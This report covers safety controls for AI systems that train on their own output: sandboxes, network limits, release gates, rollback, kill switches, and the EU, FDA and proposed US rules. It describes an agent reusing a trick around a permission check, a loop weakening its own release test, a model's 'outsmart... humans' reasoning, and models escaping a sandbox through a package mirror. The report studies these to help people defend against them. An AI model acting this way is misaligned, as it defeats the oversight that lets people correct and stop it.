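# Controls for organisations whose AI models train on their own output: sandboxes, staged release, limited permissions and shutdown

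## How a model trains on its own output, and where controls attach

A self-training loop is a repeated process in which an AI system produces some of the tasks, data, feedback or edits that change that same system. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, normally learns from text that people wrote and then from exercises that people chose. In a self-training loop, the model writes exercises for itself or edits the software around it, and the next round starts from the changed system. People do little work per round. The approach is attractive largely because it saves money, since good exercises written by people are scarce and a computer can check some kinds of answer, such as what a program prints, almost for free.

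Most published work on these loops is very new. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% had appeared in 2026, though their search favoured recent work. The controls proposed for these loops are mostly older and come from software engineering and computer security, such as isolated environments, staged releases, logs and off switches. Each control acts at a particular point in the loop.

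### One round, step by step

A full round has six steps. The system proposes tasks, attempts them and receives a score for each attempt. A training procedure updates the system from those scores. The updated version is then evaluated, and the organisation decides whether to release it.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system called the Absolute Zero Reasoner that performs the first four steps with no human-written exercises. It is an ordinary pretrained language model, in versions from 3 to 14 billion parameters, that writes coding tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Every task starts from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that yields a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples, some of which stay hidden until the check. The only seed the researchers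 supplied was a function that returns its input.

In the proposal step, the model is given a few of its earlier tasks and told to write something different. A Python interpreter then runs each proposed program. The system keeps the task if the program finishes without an error, returns something, uses none of the listed packages that could damage the Python environment, and gives the same output on two separate runs. That output becomes the official answer, so no person writes the question or the solution.

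The solver then attempts the surviving tasks, and the executor checks the answers. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores −0.5, and a badly formatted answer scores −1.

The proposer's reward is less obvious. The model attempts each proposed task several times, which gives an average solve rate *s* between 0 and 1. The reward for having proposed the task is then:

- 0, if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
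- 1 − *s*, otherwise

The proposer therefore gets a reward of 0 for a task that the solver never solves, 0.75 for a solve rate of 0.25, 0.1 for a solve rate of 0.9, and 0 again for a task that the solver always solves. The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver still occasionally solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, for example, one success gives the proposer 0.875 and no success gives it 0. This encourages the proposer to set tasks at the limit of the solver's ability, which changes as training continues. The reward does not depend on what a task is about.

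In the update step, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely in both roles. The next iteration begins immediately with the new weights. The published algorithm has no step for comparing them with the old ones and rejecting them. Zhao and colleagues measured the results outside the loop, using standard benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 after it trained only on coding tasks it had created itself.

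Zhao and colleagues also reported, without having looked for it, that a version built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying passages in its written reasoning. In one, which they called the "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This is weak evidence of danger, because a strange sentence in a small model's reasoning is very different from a harmful act. But the reward depended only on the answer and its format, so nothing in training would have discouraged such a passage. The researchers acknowledge that they did not address how to manage such a system safely, and say that it still needs oversight.

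A later, smaller experiment shows what the fifth step can look like. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write programs in the language Lua and predict what each would print. Programs that it got wrong at least once in four tries went into a growing pool, with the interpreter's output as the correct answer. Each round trained a new adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged original model, on the whole pool. The result was a candidate update, which had to be tested before it could replace the incumbent, the version then in use. The test used 400 programs kept out of training and another 300 that checked whether old abilities had survived. A separate program ran a different test and produced its own verdict.

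"Release" can mean that an accepted candidate becomes the model that writes the next round's programs, as in Schröder's loop. In a company, it more often means that customers or staff start using the new version. A candidate can do damage in either case, and an organisation that controls only release to users still lets an untested model produce the next round's training data.

### Changing the weights and changing the harness

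Both of these examples change the model's weights. Many loops instead change the harness, which is the prompts, rules, tools and code that turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions and reading the results. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model and its evaluator fixed and let the model revise only its own harness. In each round, the agent works through a set of tasks and the system groups the failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The system tests each edit on those tasks and on a second set whose records the model never sees. It keeps the edit if the pass rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither. For one model, the edits that were kept made the agent create required output files earlier and stop unproductive series of tool calls.

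A harness edit is text or code, so a reviewer can read it, compare it with the previous version and restore the old file. A training run can slightly change billions of weights, and a reviewer finds out what changed mainly by testing how the model behaves. Undoing the run means loading an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Harness edits deserve the same care as training runs, even when they look minor. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) counts changes to prompt templates, tool definitions and memory rules as updates that need version records and tests, just as new weights do.

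Some systems now combine harness work with weight training, which *SIA* (2026) describes as two largely separate research traditions. *SIA* does both in one loop because, it argues, harness edits mostly fix software hygiene, such as parsing and retries, and rarely add reasoning that the underlying model could not already produce.

The distinction between readable edits and opaque training is also becoming less clear. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported on work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, in which a 27-billion-parameter model directly altered some of its own weights without a training run. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent and treats each change as an explicit edit that people can read, test and undo. If this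 also works for larger changes, weight edits would become less opaque.

For safety, what a change affects matters more than whether it is made to the weights or the harness. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish three kinds of change, using the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, which changes how it works. It might revise the rule that picks its training examples so that more of them show this mistake being corrected, which changes how it learns. Or it might revise the procedure by which it revises such rules, which affects every later update. Safety checks designed for the old procedure may not fit what the new one produces. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that make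 this last kind of change and reuse the result.

### Who approves a change

Loops also differ in how much a person sees. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, a machine does the scoring, but people audit the results and decide about deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the work in their survey has a human on the loop. They add that the leading AI companies' practice is visible only through what those companies choose to publish, so the true spread may be different.

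Which category a system belongs in depends partly on what counts as one round. No person reviewed any single update to the Absolute Zero Reasoner during training. The researchers tested the finished models afterwards and released them, so human judgement came only once and covered the combined result of all the updates.

No one can read every step of a training run that repeatedly updates the weights, and a rule requiring it would stop the loop. It is probably more useful for an organisation to decide how many updates may accumulate before a person must review them, and which kinds of change always need a person's review. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) still described fully autonomous self-evolution as aspirational. A year later, according to The Rio Times, Fan and co-authors had a model that edited its own weights in a few hours on one graphics chip,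 and their paper called for a person to approve every self-made model.

### Why a single test is not enough

When a model trains on its own output, a test result describes a version that the next training round replaces. In ordinary software testing, a team freezes a version, tests it and releases that same version, so the result stays valid for as long as the version is in use.

Repeating the test on every version helps, but it does not deal with the way faults pass from one version to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both stumble on the same way around a permission check. One uses the trick once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it in its skill library and, because finishing the task this way earned a high score, uses it again in later work. A model that trains on records of that work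 can pick up the shortcut too, and deleting the original skill would then no longer remove it.

Selection can make matters worse even when the average proposal is no worse than before. Gong and colleagues give a way to measure this. Suppose each candidate *k* has a measured risk *r*(*k*), makes up a share *q*(*k*) of the proposals, and has a weight *p*(*k*) after selection. The shift in risk that selection causes is then

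Σ *p*(*k*)·*r*(*k*) − Σ *q*(*k*)·*r*(*k*).

In their example, two equally common candidates act harmfully in 10% and 30% of cases, so the average risk is 20%. If the scoring always selects the riskier candidate, perhaps because shortcuts finish more tasks, the risk rises by ten percentage points in one round. An organisation can calculate this shift only if it keeps and tests the candidates it rejected.

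OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless real case of the whole path. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit also grew in answers that did not use it. Some of the model's outputs then went into later training data, where OpenAI found many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and it showed the habit although it never launched with the personality.

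OpenAI's staff ran that training pipeline, so the loop was not closed, and the mentions of goblins were harmless. But every model in the series would have passed a one-time test, because one goblin in one answer is not a fault and the pattern was visible only across versions. The mechanism is not limited to harmless quirks, and researchers have measured self-trained models becoming less safe in similar ways.

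Pu and colleagues therefore separate three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that a particular update meets the requirements. The second is that later versions built on it still meet them. The third is that, when the improvement procedure itself changes, the updates that follow are still good and still properly checked. A conventional pre-release test supports only the first claim.

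### Proposing, selecting and committing an update

If faults spread because one process generates changes, scores them and applies them, the natural response is to pull those functions apart. Gong and colleagues write a round of improvement as three operations. An *updater* uses the current system and its recent experience to generate a set of candidate updates. An *evaluator* guides the choice of one candidate from the set. A separate operation applies the chosen update to the system and so produces the next version. In their notation, with *S*ₜ for the system at round *t* and Δₜ* for the selected update, that last operation is

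*S*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₜ, Δₜ*).

Nothing in the notation implies that the new version is better, or safer.

Gong and colleagues use "propose" to mean proposing a change to the system, whereas the Absolute Zero Reasoner proposes tasks. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the rewards shape the weight change and the training procedure applies it immediately, so there is no point at which a candidate change could be checked before it takes effect.

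Keeping the candidate as a separate copy creates that moment. The incumbent keeps running in the meantime, so rejecting the candidate disrupts nobody. The power to approve updates can also be given to someone who cannot propose them. Gong and colleagues insist that a good test result is evidence for accepting an update, but does not by itself authorise anyone to deploy it or to give the system new permissions.

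An evaluator's independence is a matter of degree. In Schröder's experiment, the program that held the exam signed its verdicts with a cryptographic key that the learning system did not have, so the learner could not forge a pass. Schröder points out that the key does not protect against the experimenter, who ran both programs. Gong and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that two evaluators with the same blind spots will approve the same bad updates, however carefully an organisation keeps them apart.

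### The controls and where they act

The table defines the controls and places each at the steps where it does most of its work.

| Control | What it is | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment that limits what model-written code can reach. | Proposing, attempting and scoring, whenever such code runs |
| Egress limits | Rules that block or restrict egress, the network traffic leaving an environment. | The same steps, and training itself |
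| Least privilege | Each process has only the permissions its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them. | Every step, above all attempts that use tools and updates that write to weights or harness files |
| Held-out test | A test whose items stay away from training and from the system under test. | Evaluation |
| Release gate | A test or decision that a candidate update must pass before it moves to the next stage of use. | Between update and release, and between stages of release |
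| Shadow run | The candidate works on real inputs, but its outputs take no effect. | The end of evaluation, before any real use |
| Canary release | The candidate gets a small share of real work before wider release. | The first stage of release |
| Drift detection | A comparison of the system's current inputs or behaviour with a reference period, with an alarm if they move too far apart. | After release, and from one round to the next |
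| Rollback | A return to an earlier saved version after an update proves harmful. | After release; it relies on copies saved before each update |
| Signed log | A record of actions with cryptographic protection, so that later alteration shows. | Every step |
| Human approval | A person must agree before a high-impact action: one that is costly, hard to reverse or affects people outside the team. | Release, and any attempt that acts on the outside world |
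| Kill switch | A mechanism by which an authorised person or an automatic rule halts the system, whether or not the system cooperates. | Any step |

Several of these controls do little alone. Rollback is useless if nobody notices the harm, so it depends on drift detection or complaints. It may also leave part of the damage in place, because restoring last month's weights does not remove the training data that the faulty version generated in the meantime. A signed log lets someone find that data.

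All of them also depend on the loop being unable to change its own controls, a condition that is easy to break in a system built to edit itself. If an agent may rewrite any file in its harness, and the release test is one of those files, then weakening the test is a permitted edit and may well be the quickest way to a higher score. Gong and colleagues therefore want limits on what a system may modify to rest on controls that the affected components cannot override, and *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) formally requires that the improver cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. In practice, this means keeping the tests, permissions, log and off switch where the loop has no write access.

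## What checklists, standards and laws ask for

An organisation that wants to put controls around a self-training loop can draw on deployment checklists from researchers, frameworks for managing AI from standards bodies, and rules on logs, oversight and shutdown that legislators in the EU and the US have passed or proposed. A company can ignore a checklist in a research paper, but it can be fined for breaking the EU's AI Act. All of these documents record what their writers think an organisation should do, but few report what happened when an organisation did it.

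### Checklists for agents that change themselves

Some of the most specific advice comes from research papers. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how agents became less safe as they changed their own weights, memory, tools and workflows, and included an eleven-item checklist for anyone deploying such agents. The 2025 survey of self-evolving agents has a 21-item checklist. Gong and colleagues propose four general controls: boundaries on what the system may modify, a gate before any update takes effect, independent verification and authorisation, and records that allow recovery.

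| Control | Shao and colleagues | 2025 survey | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Hard limits on processor, memory, network and file use | No default access to host files, the network or sensitive processes; limits on processor, memory and running time | A sandboxed branch for each candidate update |
| Tools and permissions | Security scans of every new or changed tool | Scans that also cover third-party code; approval for high-risk tools | No power for a system to expand its own permissions |
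| Test before an update | A safety-critical test suite | A "golden dataset" of safety-critical prompts | Safety and performance tests, including effects on other components |
| Shadow run | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| Canary release | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Approval of updates | Human review if goals or safety constraints would change | The same | An authority separate from the proposer, for all persistent updates |
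| Log | A permanent record of every self-modification | The same, with the trigger and the outcome | Links from each update to its source, test evidence, verifier and dependants |
| Rollback | A tested return to a validated state | One-click return, with regular tests | Return, plus checks on everything derived from the bad update |
| Monitoring | Alarms for unusual actions or resource use; automated attacks | The same, plus alerts for sudden jumps in scores | Tests for recurrence after a repair |
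| Shutdown | Part of the incident plan | Part of the incident plan | Absent from the four controls |

The two checklists are similar on most rows, but they give different examples of what needs human approval. Shao and colleagues want mandatory approval for high-stakes operations, such as calls to other programs and file writes. A coding agent does both constantly, so if a team took the examples literally, a reviewer would face hundreds of requests a day and would probably stop reading them. The survey's examples are large payments, deletion of data and messages to people outside the organisation, which are rarer and easier to judge. The survey also sorts tools by risk, so that a harmless tool does not need the same permission as one that can write to the file system.

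Both lists include a safety test before a self-modified component goes live, but neither gives a pass mark. Suppose the current version gives an unsafe answer to one of 500 test prompts and a candidate update gives unsafe answers to three. The difference may be due to chance or may be the start of a decline. A team using either checklist would still have to decide whether to accept the candidate, how many times to repeat the test and whether a large gain in ability could make up for a small loss in safety.

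The lists also give little detail on who makes that decision. A system could satisfy the item on testing by running the tests itself and accepting its own update, as long as the update did not change its goals or safety constraints. Gong and colleagues call for separating the power to propose an update from the power to approve it, which would close this gap. They are strictest about changes to the evaluator or the update procedure, which must be approved by an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. In their example, a coding agent may propose new skills but may not edit the security tests. They also apply the idea to information. Checking where a piece of experience came from can stop untrusted text from becoming a lasting memory or a training example.

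Gong and colleagues also ask for more during recovery. Under both checklists, the agent returns to an earlier safe version. Gong and colleagues would also have the organisation find the skills, workflows and later models derived from the bad update, quarantine or re-test them, and watch for the fault to come back once the system resumes learning. This requires good records from the start, and they accept that gaps in those records limit how far anyone can trust the repair. They would scale the safeguards to an update's scope, its persistence and how far it could spread, so a local prompt edit would need less than a change to a component that several systems share.

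None of the three documents includes canary release, although it is routine in ordinary software. They also don't include a kill switch that works independently of the agent, since both checklists treat shutdown as a step in a written plan. Both checklists include "immutable" logs but don't specify what would stop an agent with enough access from altering them. A control's absence from these documents is weak evidence against it, because the checklists are short and focus more on how an agent changes than on how a company ships software.

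### Whether a deployed system should change its weights at all

The checklists are written for organisations that will let their agents modify themselves, and they aim to make this safe. Roitman's technical guide to building agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is stricter and treats an agent's changes to its own weights as out of scope for production systems. An agent may still add to its skills, but each new skill needs a sandbox test, a version number and human review.

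The argument for treating changes to weights differently from changes to code depends on how well people can oversee the system. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own code while its underlying model stays fixed. Its main safeguard is observability, meaning people can oversee everything the system does. This works reasonably well because it would be hard, though not impossible, for a fixed model to hide messages in its written reasoning. The paper calls observability alone "clearly inadequate" once the weights change too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that any weight update invalidates earlier safety results, so the system needs new adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.

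These arguments support a ban on weight changes that take effect in a live system without a pause. They are weaker against a company that trains a candidate model offline, tests it from scratch and then releases it as a new version, as developers already do with ordinary models. The scope of Roitman's rule therefore depends on what counts as production. If the word covers only systems that serve users, the rule would apply to an agent that retrains itself every night on the day's work, but not to the Absolute Zero Reasoner, whose self-training ended before release.

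The survey's own recommendations are less strict than Roitman's. It says engineers should treat a self-improving agent as untrusted code, run it in a protected environment, and control self-modification with layered permissions.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns several of these recommendations into duties. Most of the relevant articles cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or acts as a safety component in certain products. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, while the deployer, which uses the system, has fewer.

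Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This affects design as well as staffing, because someone has to work out what a safe state is. Stopping a program that ranks job applications in the middle of a list does little harm, but software that controls a machine may have to finish a movement first.

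Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing self-training. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This wording fits a hiring tool that learns from the careers of people it selected. It fits less well when a model's outputs are accurate and unbiased but training on them makes it more willing to follow harmful instructions. A regulator might address that case under the Act's broader requirements on risk management and robustness.

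Under the Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system normally triggers a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This gives providers a reason to limit what a loop may change. A provider could describe a monthly retraining on a known kind of data and state how performance may vary. It could hardly do so for a system that revises its own method of improvement, because nobody would know at the first assessment what the later changes would be.

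The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, so a company that uses a self-training loop only to develop its next model is largely outside these articles until it releases the result or puts it to use. Most general chatbots and coding assistants also fall outside them because they are not high-risk systems. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but these duties include no equivalent of the stop button.

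The original text would have applied the high-risk articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to systems inside products that other EU safety laws cover from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest.

### Approving changes in advance: medical devices in the US

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to go back to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed version, which would be slow and costly for software that retrains regularly. To address this, Congress allowed predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

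The FDA's final guidance for AI software, from December 2024, divides a plan for modifying the software into three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out a protocol for each modification, covering the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. For example, a plan for software that reads chest scans might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, but require each new version to reach a minimum accuracy on a separate set of test images before release.

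In this report's terms, the protocol is a release gate with a pass mark written down before anyone has seen the candidate. The research checklists don't include a pass mark set in advance. A team that sets the mark after seeing the results can always find a reason to accept. The plan can also cover updates that software applies automatically. A person does not have to approve each of these updates, but people at the FDA review the boundaries beforehand.

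The approach works because it is narrow. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must generally keep its intended use. A general-purpose agent that writes its own exercises lacks the single task and measurable error rate of software that reads scans, and its developer could not list in advance what it might learn. An organisation could still use the method for one part of a training loop, for example by setting in advance which files an agent may edit and how far any test score may fall.

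### Voluntary standards

Where products are not regulated, many organisations turn to general standards, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that an organisation have mechanisms, and people with assigned responsibility, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, but it leaves the design to the organisation. The framework is useful mainly for pairing the mechanism with a named responsibility, since an off switch helps little if nobody on duty has the authority to use it.

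ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers how an organisation manages AI overall. Its controls include monitoring a system in operation and deciding when to keep event logs. It is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify a company against it, and a customer can require the certificate in a contract. The certificate is evidence about management processes and does not show that a particular system will stop when told to. A self-training loop may also produce a new version of that system long before the next audit.

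### Shutdown bills in the US Congress

In 2026 several members of Congress tried to make some of these controls compulsory. The most detailed proposal on shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. A supporter quoted in Lieu's press release says the bill is needed because no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. That is broadly true in the US. The EU does require that AI systems can be stopped, but only high-risk ones.

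The bill would bind very few companies. It covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It would apply only to companies that offer the technology to third parties, for instance through a hosted service, and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year, so the number of companies covered could rise or fall.

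A covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the technology down

The department would also have to consider a graduated scheme for cases where there is credible evidence of danger but no disaster yet. A company might slow the system, cut its computing power, disable one capability, or move the work to a backup or an earlier version, which is rollback, although the bill does not use the word. A graduated scheme makes sense because shutting down a widely used model could itself cause harm, and the bill has the department weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Engineers disagree about how to build a shutdown switch and whether it would work on a capable system.

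The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include several events that need not hurt anyone, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding a capability from a monitor. Loss of control also counts, and one of the bill's examples is a system that alters its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation. A company would not trigger an order by provoking such behaviour in a structured, controlled test.

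The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost as much as it earned from the technology in a year.

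The bill leaves gaps for self-training loops. It covers technology that a company offers to others, so it probably excludes a model that exists only inside the company. Its list of required abilities mentions inference and user access but not training. Stopping inference would still stall most loops, because the model has to run to produce new tasks and attempts, but a training job could continue on data it already had. A loop that rewrites its own safety rules is an incident only if nobody authorised it, so that part of the definition might never apply to a developer that gave its system broad permission to edit itself.

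Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether those actions fall within accepted uses. WLRN listed the bill as not yet formally introduced on 16 September, but IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two had introduced it. IANS described its aim as national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks. The direct duty would fall on NIST, whose guidelines do not normally bind private companies unless another law or a contract makes them compulsory. The bill could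 still be widely useful, because it concerns any organisation that has agents on its network, not only the few that train the largest models.

Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would apply more directly to training. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four cosponsors. It would require audits and assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could apply to a self-training loop before any customer had used the resulting model.

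The prospects for all of these were poor in the autumn. After 14 September, the House had only one week in session before a break until the midterm elections. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a separate Senate proposal, which would require developers to prove that they were taking reasonable care, as unlikely to pass. It gave as the reason that President Trump had said existing powers were adequate and suggested that he would not sign new rules. His position is also an obstacle to the House bills. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

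### What agreement on a list is worth

Both research checklists include isolation, tests before an update, permanent records, rollback and human approval of serious actions, and Gong and colleagues' controls include most of these. The EU's law and the general standards also include logs and some means of stopping a system. This is reasonable evidence that people who have thought about the problem consider these controls sensible, and an organisation that lacks them should be able to explain why.

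The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The two checklists share at least two authors. The survey cites Shao and colleagues for most of the risks that its list addresses, and both recommend some of the same security tools. Other items come from ordinary software security, which has a much longer record, but mostly with programs that do not rewrite themselves. The lists may therefore agree because they draw on the same sources, and they could agree even where those sources are wrong.

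Agreement on the listed controls doesn't show that they work. Shao and colleagues call their measures "necessary, but not sufficient", but their evidence doesn't establish even that the measures are necessary. That would require comparing similar agents with and without each control. They also propose a two-stage check for new tools, in which a security scan is run before an agent adopts a tool and a second model re-evaluates the tool at each reuse, but they state that they did not test this check. Gong and colleagues say the effectiveness of their controls depends on the threat and on having enforceable boundaries.

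A law can require a provider to install a stop button, and an inspector can confirm that it is there, but neither the law nor the inspection shows that the button would halt a system that had copied its work elsewhere. The FDA's plans come closest to supplying evidence, because each update has to pass a test that the manufacturer set in advance, though a pass is evidence only about that device and that change.

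## Engineering designs for confinement: sandboxes, network limits and tool permissions

The checklists include a sandbox and limited permissions but don't specify how to build them. Several companies have described how they built theirs, mostly for training coding agents. These training systems run thousands of programs at a time, all written by a model seconds earlier and not read by any person. People usually still choose the tasks, so few of these systems are fully self-training loops, but a loop in which the model writes its own tasks needs at least as much confinement.

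### Building a sandbox, layer by layer

The lightest form of isolation separates ordinary processes on one machine. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) uses two standard Linux features to give each task its own view of the file system, without a container. Each environment takes only about 100 MB of storage, which matters to a team that needs thousands. The separation stops tasks from accidentally overwriting each other's files, but it is a weak barrier against deliberate attempts to escape, because every task still runs on the same operating system.

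A container also gives a program its own view of the network and of running processes, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let code out of its container. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the container service that Amazon uses to train coding agents. In two weeks, the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. The model's code runs as root, the account with full administrative powers inside the container, and the file system is writable. Yan and colleagues list these gaps and do not claim that the service would protect against a malicious program on the same machine.

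gVisor and Kata Containers further separate the code from the shared kernel. gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. Kata Containers puts each container in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used gVisor alone at first, but a growing share of complex tasks did not run properly on it, so those tasks were moved to Kata. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a virtual machine for full isolation and a container, which it treats as the weaker boundary, when the user and the agent both need the graphics chip.

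These layers can be stacked so that an escape takes several flaws instead of one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines around them, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. No layer is free of flaws, though. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI's tests of its own defences led it to contribute security fixes to the Linux kernel, Docker's container software, gVisor and Kata.

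Inside the sandbox, a read-only file system lets the code write only to one working folder, so it cannot alter the Python interpreter or the test tools. Starting a fresh container for every attempt removes anything the last attempt left behind. Starting containers takes time, so Sandman can reuse a grading container up to eight times. Before each reuse, it restores files, packages and processes that earlier graders changed, but it checks only those on its list.

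Limits on processor use, memory and running time stop one attempt from taking resources the others need. The limits also have to cover idle sandboxes. In one stress test, cancelled requests left at least 4,181 more containers running than there were agents to use them, so Yan and colleagues rewrote the clean-up.

### Network limits that the workload cannot change

The safest default for outbound traffic is to block every destination except those explicitly approved. A list of forbidden addresses fails as soon as a program finds one that nobody thought to forbid. In *Steerability via constraints*, all traffic must pass through a single proxy, a program that forwards requests, and the proxy refuses any site not on its approved list. The host machine's kernel enforces this from outside the sandbox by rejecting traffic that does not go through the proxy. Because the proxy does not decrypt traffic,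 it can identify the site an agent contacts but cannot inspect the data sent. An agent could therefore still send data out through any approved site that accepts uploads.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) keeps these rules out of the agent's reach by putting them in a privileged helper container beside the agent's own. Sandman uses set-up containers that install the rules before the agent's container starts. The agent's container lacks the permission to change them, even though its code runs as root.

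Sandboxes need limits on incoming traffic too. Yan and colleagues had blocked outgoing traffic from the sandboxes but found that an unrelated container on Amazon's cluster could still run commands in them. A program that reached a grading sandbox this way could have changed the score. Each sandbox now has its own secret token, which a caller must present with every request except a health check.

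Amazon uses Kubernetes to start and manage containers across a cluster of machines. Whoever controls Kubernetes can undo most of the other limits, so Sandman's containers have no credentials for it. Even the service that creates the sandboxes cannot write network policies. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) reported similar cluster-level controls at OpenAI, including admission rules that can reject a workload before it starts and a requirement that more than one person approve access to sensitive resources.

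### Why supporting services belong inside the boundary

Training code constantly needs software packages, and letting every sandbox download them from public sites would open many routes to the internet. The usual solution is a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages and serves copies. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident, its research containers used mirrors for this reason, and some could also read web pages through a central cache. Such a container appears on a diagram to have no internet connection, but it can reach a mirror that does, and the models in that incident got out through the mirror. Alibaba has also had a sandbox fail during training.

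GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that any approved destination the model can take over extends the sandbox's reach to everything that destination can connect to. An organisation must therefore assess the package mirror as part of the sandbox. GitLab recommends setting alerts for unusual traffic, letting the mirror contact only the package registries it serves, and blocking its management functions, which a program that only downloads packages never needs. Any internal service that untrusted code can reach should be as well defended as one on the public internet.

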